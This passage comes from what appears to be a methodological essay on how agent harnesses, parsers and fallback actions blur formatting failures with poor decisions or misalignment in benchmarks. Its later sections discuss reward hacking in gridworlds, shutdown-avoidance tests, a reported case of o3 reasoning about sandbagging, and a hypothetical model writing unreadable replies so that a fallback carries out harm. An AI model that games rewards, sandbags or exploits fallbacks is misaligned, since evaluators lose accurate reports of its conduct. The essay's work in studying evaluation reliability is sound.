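| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma4, 2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |

Of the 26 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B under the two longer prompts, 25 were format violations. Gemini still completed every task in the two categories that mainly involved editing or repairing a file. It failed mostly on tasks that required JSON. On questions about the contents of files, its score fell from perfect with the light prompt to zero with the strict one. Cho argues that long procedural instructions lead the model to describe its work in prose when it should output only the JSON.

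Cho concludes that the models could solve the tasks but couldn't keep explanatory text out of their answers. The error labels alone don't establish this, because software assigned them automatically and, as in AgentBench, a reply had to pass the format check before any other error could count. Gemini's results are better evidence. It solved 23 of the 24 tasks when the prompt was short, and a few extra paragraphs probably didn't remove its ability to read a configuration file.

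The weaker models, LLaMA 3.2 and the small Qwen model, mostly changed the wrong file instead, which looks much more like a poor decision. But the prompt still mattered, since the small Qwen model failed every task with the light prompt and solved more than half with the balanced one, which listed the permitted files.

Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 58.3% is about 37% to 78%. The fall from 95.8% is probably real, but the difference between the balanced and strict prompts could easily be due to chance.

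A usage limit could also have distorted the study's results. During the strict test of GPT-OSS-120B, the account reached its daily token quota, and the last twelve tasks came back empty. Cho noticed and reran them, and the model passed nine, bringing its total score to 87.5%. If the empty replies had counted as failures, the score would have been 50%, and the strict prompt would have appeared to badly harm the model's performance.

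### Valid runs and solved tasks

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured validity for whole runs in a much larger experiment. They paired four models with four general-purpose harnesses and tested the pairs on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. Their Valid Completion Rate is the share of runs that end normally and leave a result that the benchmark's software can evaluate, whether or not the result is correct. It differs from the per-turn validity rate because a run with several format errors still counts as valid if the agent recovers, while a run that times out counts as invalid even if every reply was well formed.

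The table shows two of the models on 45 software repairs, each of which would take an experienced developer at least an hour.

| Harness | Kimi K2.7, valid runs | Kimi K2.7, solved | Qwen3.6-35B, valid runs | Qwen3.6-35B, solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepAgents | 25.6% | 15.6% | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| OpenCode | 95.0% | 48.9% | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| Pi CLI | 96.1% | 42.2% | 92.2% | 25.0% |
| Codex CLI | 39.4% | 10.6% | 98.3% | 26.7% |

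Kimi solved more than twice as many tasks as Qwen with OpenCode, but fewer than half as many with Codex CLI. A benchmark that used only Codex CLI would have ranked Qwen above Kimi, which is the wrong order for anyone planning to use OpenCode.

Invalid runs explain only part of Kimi's drop. Even if all of its successes with Codex CLI came from valid runs, Kimi solved at most 27% of those runs, compared with at least 46% of its valid runs with OpenCode. Either Kimi also performed worse in valid runs with Codex CLI, or those runs happened to involve harder tasks.

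The formula for separate decisions applies exactly here, with a whole run as the unit. For a third model, MiniMax M3, Zhang and colleagues give enough detail to fill in every term:

| Harness | Valid runs | Solved among valid runs | Solved among other runs | Solved overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepAgents | 47.8% | 53.5% | 10.6% | 31.1% |
| Codex CLI | 70.6% | 43.3% | 0% | 30.6% |

MiniMax's overall results with Codex CLI and DeepAgents are almost equal, but it finished far more runs with Codex CLI and solved a larger share of its finished runs with DeepAgents. DeepAgents also gained a few points from runs that repaired the software and then ended abnormally. If invalid runs count as zero, as in the researchers' joint score, DeepAgents drops to 25.6% and Codex CLI moves ahead. The better harness for MiniMax therefore depends on whether a correct repair should count when the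 run then ends abnormally.

A low Valid Completion Rate may have causes other than bad formatting. On a benchmark with very long contexts, 251 of Kimi's 300 runs with DeepAgents ended in errors, and 235 of those looked like timeouts. A model can also have a high rate and still do the tasks badly. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks that last several simulated days, Kimi completed every run validly with Codex CLI but scored 12.0 out of 100. With OpenCode, 88% of its runs were valid and it scored 70.4.

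Kimi sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was about to act, then produced neither an action nor any visible text, which could partly explain its low scores. Zhang and colleagues found this in 40.5% of its ClawMark runs with Pi CLI and 6.75% of those with Codex CLI, but in none with the other two harnesses. The runs still ended normally, so they counted as valid. This can't be the main cause, though, because affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below unaffected ones in the same harness. A general lack of ability is also unlikely to be the cause because scores differed so much between harnesses, but the reason for that difference remains unclear.

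The importance of the harness also varies between benchmarks. On the benchmark with very long contexts, differences between harnesses accounted for 67% of the variation in average success rates, differences between models for 9%, and particular pairings for 23%. On VitaBench, which simulates services such as deliveries and travel bookings, at least 98% of runs were valid for every pairing of model and harness, yet success rates ranged from 23% to 51%. Invalid runs can't explain a spread that large, so a low score there is much better evidence of poor decisions, although the harness can still affect those decisions through its prompts and its handling of memory.

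### Is formatting part of the skill?

A natural objection is that an agent has to follow formats in real use, so its score should drop when it doesn't. If software expects a number and the agent returns a paragraph, the customer gets nothing useful, however good the analysis is. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from businesses, reports reasonable analyses that scored poorly because the next step couldn't use their format.

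The objection is correct about deployment, and it justifies a low score for the agent as a whole, but it doesn't justify attributing that score to poor judgment. The distinction matters because a developer can often fix a format problem with a better prompt, a more careful parser or constrained decoding, none of which would teach a model to choose better moves. Measured formatting skill also depends partly on how strict the parser is.

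The sensible response is to report formatting separately. *FireBench* (2026) does this for business applications. Its output-format category has 1,000 question-answering tests under 21 format requirements and 300 programming tests. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) takes a similar view of command-line tasks. It calls a misplaced dollar sign or an unexpected JSON key a clerical error. It says models should get such details right, but calls tasks that are hard only for this reason uninteresting. In the berry game, the equivalent is to publish v and G beside the total score.

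Another response is to give every model the same harness. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper by some of the researchers behind UniACE. It separates the question of which model contributes more under a fixed harness from the question of which complete product performs best, and argues that only a fixed harness lets researchers attribute a difference in scores to the models.

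That is true in a limited sense. With everything else held constant, the difference must come from the model, but it may reflect how well the model suits that particular harness. A different fixed harness could reverse the ranking, as happened with Kimi and Qwen. Sharing a single harness makes a comparison reproducible, but the harness can still favor some models over others.

### A crossed design

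To separate formatting failures from poor decisions, the experimenter has to test every model with every format, which is called a crossed design. In the invented example below, each of two models plays in two formats, an "Action:" line and function calls, and the fallback action is again good 20% of the time.

| Model and format | Validity rate | Good choices on valid turns | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
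| Model A, "Action:" line | 70% | 85% | 65.5% |
| Model A, function call | 98% | 85% | 83.7% |
| Model B, "Action:" line | 98% | 70% | 69.0% |
| Model B, function call | 98% | 70% | 69.0% |

B looks like the better player if we test only with the "Action:" line. Comparing those results with the function-call results shows that A lost points because of its formatting, since its choices on valid turns were equally good in both formats. If A had scored 65% with both formats and nearly always given valid replies, poor decisions would have been the more likely explanation.

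Zhang and colleagues look for pairs of models and harnesses that work unusually badly together. They calculate the validity expected if the two effects simply add up, which is the model's average plus the harness's average minus the overall average. On the software repairs, Kimi averaged 64.0% across harnesses, Codex CLI averaged 76.9% across models, and the overall average was 81.8%, giving an expected validity of 59.1% for the pair. The actual value was 39.4%, nearly 20 points lower, so something about this pairing caused trouble beyond the average weaknesses of either part. The gap depends on which models and harnesses are compared, so it is useful for choosing which runs to read but isn't a fixed property of the pair.

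Each harness in that experiment had its own prompts, memory and error handling. To isolate the effect of the format, the experimenter has to keep these the same and change only how the model states its action. Each model also needs the same room to reason in both formats.

Complete games would still diverge after the first invalid output. The experimenter can avoid this by saving a few hundred states from earlier games and giving each one to every model in every format. All the models then face identical decisions, no error affects a later turn, and the formula for the score is exact. The same design can include the copying task as an extra condition, in which the prompt names the action to take. If A fails 28% of the time when it only has to copy "harvest" into an "Action:" line, its trouble with that format doesn't come from having to choose an action.

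## Formatting failures that look like misalignment or hide it

Some experiments use games to find out whether a model will do harm, not how well it plays. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers or users would reject. Suppose the berry patch regrows only if the players leave the last three berries alone. The prompt says so, and the log shows M taking them. An experimenter who concludes that M is disposed to strip the patch is assuming three things:

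1. M chose the action.
2. M understood what the action would do.
3. M had an acceptable alternative and a way to express it.

If all three are true, the harvest is evidence about M, though a few harvests under one prompt don't show how M would act under other prompts.

Conversely, if the log shows M leaving the last berries alone, the experimenter may conclude that M is safe. That conclusion assumes that M itself chose to leave them, that M could have taken them and knew it, and that the log would have recorded any failed attempt. A harness that silently replaces invalid outputs can make this inference unsound, as well as the inference from harmful behaviour to misalignment.

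### Who chose the harvest?

Suppose M has 100 turns on berry cells where harvesting would do harm. It gives a valid reply on 80 of them and harvests on 30% of those, which makes 24 harvests. The other 20 replies are invalid, and the harness submits the first action on the list in their place. The formula that splits a score between valid and invalid turns also gives the measured harvest rate:

With harvest first: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44

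With stay first: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24

M's replies are the same in both cases, but reordering the list moves its apparent rate of harm by 20 points.

The two figures are also the limits on M's true rate. Let u be the share of invalid turns on which M would have harvested if it had given a valid reply. The true rate is then 0.24 + 0.2u. If the experimenter knows nothing about those turns, u can range from 0 to 1, so the true rate could be anything from 24% to 44%. The width of this range always equals the share of invalid turns. If 98% of replies were valid, it would run only from 29.4% to 31.4%. Dropping the invalid turns gives 30%, but this assumes that M would have harvested as often on them as on the valid turns.

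Suppose a second model always gives valid replies and harvests on 30% of turns. M looks 14 points more harmful than this model when harvest comes first, but 6 points more restrained when stay comes first. Neither result is justified, because 30% lies inside M's range.

Reading the invalid replies narrows the range. If 12 of the 20 decline to harvest, 3 clearly choose to harvest and 5 break off too early to tell, M's true rate is between 27% and 32%, before accounting for sampling error.

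The safety test *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) shows how wide such a range can get. It puts models in the role of a manager who must choose between two options, A and B. One meets a business goal but risks harm to people, such as minor injuries to farm workers, while the other avoids the harm but misses the goal. A control set has the same structure, but the harm falls on cheap furniture, so the sensible choice is to meet the goal. The parser looks for a letter after "My answer is", and any reply without a definite choice counts as wrong in both sets.

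Non-answers made up less than 5% of replies for seven of the eight configurations, and 44.51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 128 thinking tokens. The table rows marked "estimated" are based on the assumption that non-answers were equally common in both sets.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 thinking tokens | No limit on thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-answers | 44.5% | 0.2% |
| Avoided harm to people | 34.3% | 56.0% |
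| Avoided harm to people, answered cases only (estimated) | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Met the goal in the control set | 48.4% | 84.6% |
| Met the goal in the control set, answered cases only (estimated) | 87.3% | 84.8% |

Simhi and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help a model handle such dilemmas, because both of Gemini's scores rose when they removed the limit. But among the replies that contained an answer, the limited version seems to have done about as well, so the improvement could come entirely from Gemini answering more often. On the same assumption, the limited version chose the harmful option in at least 21% of cases and would have chosen it in at most 66%. Simhi and colleagues do advise caution with this configuration.

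The non-answers were probably not refusals. A search for phrases such as "cannot choose" found none in this configuration's replies, although an exact search misses other wordings. Simhi and colleagues attribute the non-answers to the thinking limit. Truncation is another plausible cause, since a limit of 1,024 tokens appears to have applied to these replies, and the one they print has several headed sections before its answer.

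Qwen3-8B is a much clearer case. It avoided harm to people in only 6.9% of cases and failed to answer in 3.5% of all cases. Even if every non-answer came from the human-harm set, the model chose the harmful option at least 87% of the time, so a fallback or scoring rule could not account for the result.

### Did the model know what it was doing?

Even when M chose an action itself, the choice may rest on a mistake about the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small grid games for studying this kind of problem. In some of them, the visible reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the games with language models to look for reward hacking, in which a system collects reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

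Çağatan and Zhao checked that the models gave valid actions before making any claim about motives. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gave valid actions 100% of the time, and the two large Qwen3 models came close. One of these, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had at first given no valid actions because it couldn't finish its reasoning within the default token limit, so they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens. A harness that silently substituted a fallback action could have produced a full set of safety scores for a model that had never made a move. They also gave the non-reasoning version of the model the higher limit in one game, and its score hardly changed (−10.2 against −9.1), so the higher limit alone doesn't explain the difference between the two versions.

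High validity supports the first premise but not the second. The prompt specified which symbol represented the model and which four moves it could make, but left out the goal, the rewards and the meaning of the other symbols, so that models wouldn't simply act out safe behaviour from a test they recognised. This precaution is sensible, but it makes harmful moves harder to interpret. In one episode, GPT-5-mini walked into lava because it had miscounted columns and believed it was below a safe gap, which a reader couldn't learn from the log of actions alone.

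The same problem affects some of the evidence for reward hacking. In Boat Race, the agent should sail round a circuit, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. GPT-5-mini fell into such a loop and described going back and forth in its reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit. But their prompt templates have no field for the reward, so it isn't clear how the model could have detected that the loop earned reward. Its average visible reward was also lower than its hidden score (9.4 against 12.7), which we would not expect if it were sacrificing the real goal for reward.

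Çağatan and Zhao tested whether Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored poorly because it didn't know the goal. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without being told. They conclude that the gap between the two models is not mainly due to the prompt, although the added instruction closed 31 of the 57 points.

In another game, a supervisor is present in only some episodes, and crossing certain tiles brings a visible penalty only when the supervisor is there. All four models took the shortcut across those tiles whether or not the supervisor was present. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would presumably avoid the tiles when the supervisor was there, so it looks more like the models didn't know what the tiles meant.

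The training experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence, because there the reward did shape the models' behaviour, whether or not they understood it. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into the Boat Race loop, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Both were well below zero before training.

Outside games, too, an agent with a harmless aim can cause damage when it turns that aim into a concrete command, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The most common error of this kind is a wrong argument. For example, an email sent to the wrong recipient could look exactly like a deliberate leak in the log.

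Simhi and colleagues tested the second premise by asking the models which option was more harmful. On a scale from 1 (the goal-directed option is much more harmful) to 7, with 4 as neutral, people gave the human-harm scenarios an average of 2.14. The models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, and their ratings for the furniture scenarios were much closer to neutral. Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest average, rated the harmful option as clearly more harmful but still chose it at least 87% of the time. This satisfies the first two premises about as well as a written test can.

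### Could it have said something else?

The third premise is harder to satisfy with a forced choice. In one scenario, GPT-5 picked the harmful option, a product that would give some students temporary discomfort, but attached conditions including session limits, an opt-out and a pilot run before launch. The parser kept only the letter A. Simhi and colleagues deliberately offered only two options to make models reveal a priority, and they acknowledge that this rules out alternative solutions. The result shows which option GPT-5 ranked higher, but not what it would have done if it could have changed the plan.

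They count a refusal as an error because a safe option was always available. That is fair for testing whether a model can resolve a dilemma. But in the human-harm set, a refusal lowers the safety score just as much as a decision to hurt someone, so the score alone doesn't show how often a model chose harm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refusals scored as failures by graders among the common ways scores mislead. Some of these refusals are explicit, but in others the model just stops engaging, which a harness is especially likely to misclassify as a formatting error.

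A longer list of actions can let a model object to a command. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models as gatekeepers for voice commands in a car. In each of 202 scenarios, the model read a command such as "Unlock all doors", with details of the speaker and the vehicle, and chose one of seven decisions: execute, refuse, ask for clarification, require confirmation, leave the operation to the driver, start an emergency response, or make no tool call because the car lacks the function.

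Their headline measure, "Decision Alignment", is the percentage of scenarios in which the model's decision exactly matches a Reference Decision that the researchers assigned under their own policy. It doesn't measure whether the model's aims are aligned. A reply counts as misaligned if the parser can't recover any of the seven labels from it. Refusing a command also counts as misaligned when the reference is "no tool call", although neither decision affects the car.

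False Executes, in which the model approves a command it should have stopped or questioned, are the more relevant measure for safety. Llama 3.2 3B matched the reference in 40.1% of scenarios, so 121 of its decisions were "misaligned", but only 6 of those were False Executes. A model that wrote only gibberish would score 0% on Decision Alignment and have no False Executes.

The rule for unreadable replies made little difference in practice. Gemini Flash broke the required JSON structure in 18 of 202 replies (8.9%), but the parser could still read a decision in all of them, and the model scored 88.1%. If Afroze and colleagues had rejected those 18 replies, its score could have dropped as low as 79.2%, below GPT-4o's 83.2%. A reader who took "misaligned" literally would then have concluded that the model had worse values, even though only the parser had changed.

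(The word has other technical uses too. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, use it for an action that does what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted and doesn't follow instructions planted by an attacker.)

### Harmless for the wrong reason

Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best safety score in the gridworld that tests whether an agent accepts interruption. A tile marked "I" may shut the agent down on its way to the goal, and a safe agent doesn't try to avoid or disable the shutdown. The model's hidden score was 41.3, around the estimated maximum of 40, while GPT-5-mini scored −17.8. Çağatan and Zhao read the replies and found that the model took "I" for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Every action was valid and the score was correct, but the result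 was not evidence that the model accepts being shut down. If the prompt had explained the tile, the model might have walked around it.

A model can also avoid harm by doing very little. When Afroze and colleagues replaced their detailed policy with general safety advice, Llama 3.2 3B made no False Executes in 161 scenarios, but it also refused all 41 commands it should have carried out. With the detailed policy, it refused 17 of the 41 and made 6 False Executes. Judged by False Executes alone, the version that refused every command it should have carried out would have been the safest.

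Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tried to separate incompetence from obedience. Six models moved around a four-by-four grid towards a goal, and each scenario ran with and without a safety rule such as "never pick up the blue key". Llama 4 Scout obeyed the key rule in 95% of episodes and Llama 4 Maverick in only 30%. But Maverick broke the rule more often because it could pick things up, whereas Scout was generally bad at it, which Potham calls an "illusion of compliance".

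The study separates the two causes only partly. Potham compares how often models obeyed with how often they reached the goal, but a model can miss the goal and still be able to pick up a key. A more direct baseline is how often each model takes the key when no rule forbids it. In an invented example, a clumsy model takes the key in 10% of episodes without the rule and 5% with it, while a capable model goes from 100% to 70%. The clumsy model obeys in 95% of episodes and the capable one in 30%, but the rule prevented half of the clumsy model's pickups and 30% of the capable one's, which is a much smaller difference.

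Potham also gives no rates of invalid output. Scout may have failed to pick up the key because it wasn't facing the key, or because the harness couldn't read its reply. The first would be a planning failure and the second a formatting failure, so neither would be obedience.

All six models scored 100% on another rule, which required them to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. A model that never manages to open a door can't break this rule, and in two of the four scenarios the ball was behind a locked door, so doing nothing was the only way to obey. Potham suggests that models follow positive instructions better than prohibitions, which may also be true.

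Failed attempts at harm can also disappear from the results. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents' responses to the same harmful requests with and without extra "skills", which came from records of earlier runs. In 50 cases, an agent that had acted safely without the skills acted unsafely with them. In 24 of those, it took an action that violated the safety policy but didn't achieve the harmful goal. An evaluation that checked only whether the goal was achieved would have counted all 24 as safe. The same thing happens in the berry game if M tries to take the last berry just after T has taken it. The harvest is illegal, so the harness submits "stay", and M appears in the log to have left the patch alone.

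### Tests that tell the causes apart

No single test checks every premise, but most are cheap once the harness saves the raw replies.

| Test | Result that points to the harness or a misunderstanding | Result that points to a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the raw replies | The harmful action isn't in M's reply, or the reasoning describes a different situation | M names the action and describes its effect correctly |
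| Compare validity across conditions | Invalid replies are more common in the condition that looks safer or more harmful | Validity is equally high in both |
| Reorder the actions | The rate of harm moves with the list | The rate stays the same |
| Change the fallback | The rate of harm moves with the fallback | The rate hardly changes |
| Add an abstain option | M abstains where it used to harvest or give invalid replies | M still harvests |
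| Question M about the rules | M can't say what the action does | M answers correctly |

The experimenter should read the raw reply behind every harmful action if there are few of them, and a random sample of the replies behind harmless ones. The turns just before a harmful action are also worth reading. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes how agents that normally behave helpfully can start exploring aimlessly after errors in their environment, and some of what they then try is unsafe. An error message from the harness could conceivably have the same effect. The harmful action would then be M's own, but it might not have occurred without the error.

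**Validity by condition.** Safety tests often compare two situations, such as one where harvesting damages the patch and one where it doesn't. Suppose M harvests on 30% of valid turns in both, but 98% of its replies are valid when harvesting is harmless and only 80% when it is harmful. If invalid replies are treated as "stay", the measured harvest rates are 29.4% and 24%, respectively. M appears to show some concern for the patch, although it harvests at the same rate on valid turns. The invalid replies may express real concern, perhaps as refusals, or M may have run out of tokens because the dilemma made it write more. Distinguishing these explanations requires reading the replies.

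The effects of list order and the fallback action need to be tested in separate runs, because reordering the list in the prompt can change both. It changes the action that the harness submits for an invalid reply if the fallback is the first option listed, and it can change M's own choices if M tends to favour early options. To isolate the harness's effect, the experimenter changes only the fallback and leaves the prompt alone. On a fixed set of saved states, switching the fallback from "stay" to "harvest" raises the measured rate by exactly the share of invalid turns, which was 20 points in the example. To isolate M's preference for a position, the experimenter shuffles the list and counts only valid replies. Simhi and colleagues could do this because they randomised which letter stood for the harmful option.

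Adding an abstain option can help show whether a model's invalid replies are formatting errors or attempts to decline. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are invalid. If adding a "decline to choose" action reduces that to 4%, and the model uses the action on 16% of turns, most of the invalid replies were probably attempts to decline. If the model ignores the new action and 20% of its replies are still invalid, a formatting problem is more likely.

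**Questions about the rules.** The experimenter can show M a saved state and ask what would happen if it harvested there, or what the symbol "I" means. This should be done in a separate conversation, because asking during the game would draw M's attention to the rule. A wrong answer is strong evidence of a misunderstanding, but a correct one is weaker evidence of understanding, since M may answer correctly and still fail to apply the rule during play.

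### Could a model fail on purpose?

A capable model might also produce invalid outputs deliberately, though the discussion above treats them as accidents or clumsy refusals. If M can predict that the fallback is "harvest", it can write nonsense and get the berry without naming that action. If the fallback is "stay", nonsense lets M avoid carrying out a harmful order without openly disobeying. M might also produce invalid outputs to appear less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging.

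The objection is reasonable, because models have considered underperforming on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer incorrectly. In another case they cite, o3 considered underperforming but then gave an honest answer. Both cases concern wrong answers rather than unreadable ones, and the second shows that a model can consider sandbagging without doing it.

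The best evidence would be that M's failures depend on what M gains from them. The experimenter takes 200 saved states, tells M in the prompt what will happen after an invalid reply, and varies only that sentence. These are invented results for three kinds of model:

| Announced fallback | M makes honest errors | M uses errors to harvest | M uses errors to avoid harvesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
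| Stay | 20% invalid | 5% invalid | 35% invalid |
| Harvest | 20% invalid | 35% invalid | 5% invalid |

With 200 states per condition, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points but not one of 30. The announcement's mention of harvesting might itself affect M, so the experimenter should repeat the test with two harmless fallbacks, such as "up" and "down". The invalid rate should also stop varying with the fallback when the prompt no longer announces it, at least on single saved states, where M cannot learn the fallback from experience.

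If M gets 99% of its lines right in the copying task, it doesn't lack the formatting skill. If its replies become unreadable mainly on turns where harvesting would do harm, and not on equally complicated harmless turns, difficulty is a poor explanation. The most direct evidence would be reasoning in which M states a plan to write unreadable replies, but the absence of such reasoning proves little, because a model may not write down everything that influences its output.

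Even a clear dependence on the fallback wouldn't prove that M had a plan. The shapers that Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained learned to produce illegal tokens because these made their rewards easier to predict, and nobody would call that a plan. Training can reward a habit of failing at convenient moments without the model representing it as a plan. For most safety purposes, such a habit would be worrying even with no plan behind it.

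The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents can be enough to show that a dangerous behaviour occurs at all. Three replies from M containing a plan to write nonsense to trigger a harvest would meet that standard, but they wouldn't show how many of its other invalid replies were deliberate. The estimate would therefore still be a range of 24% to 44%, which covers every possibility from none of the invalid turns being deliberate harvests to all of them.
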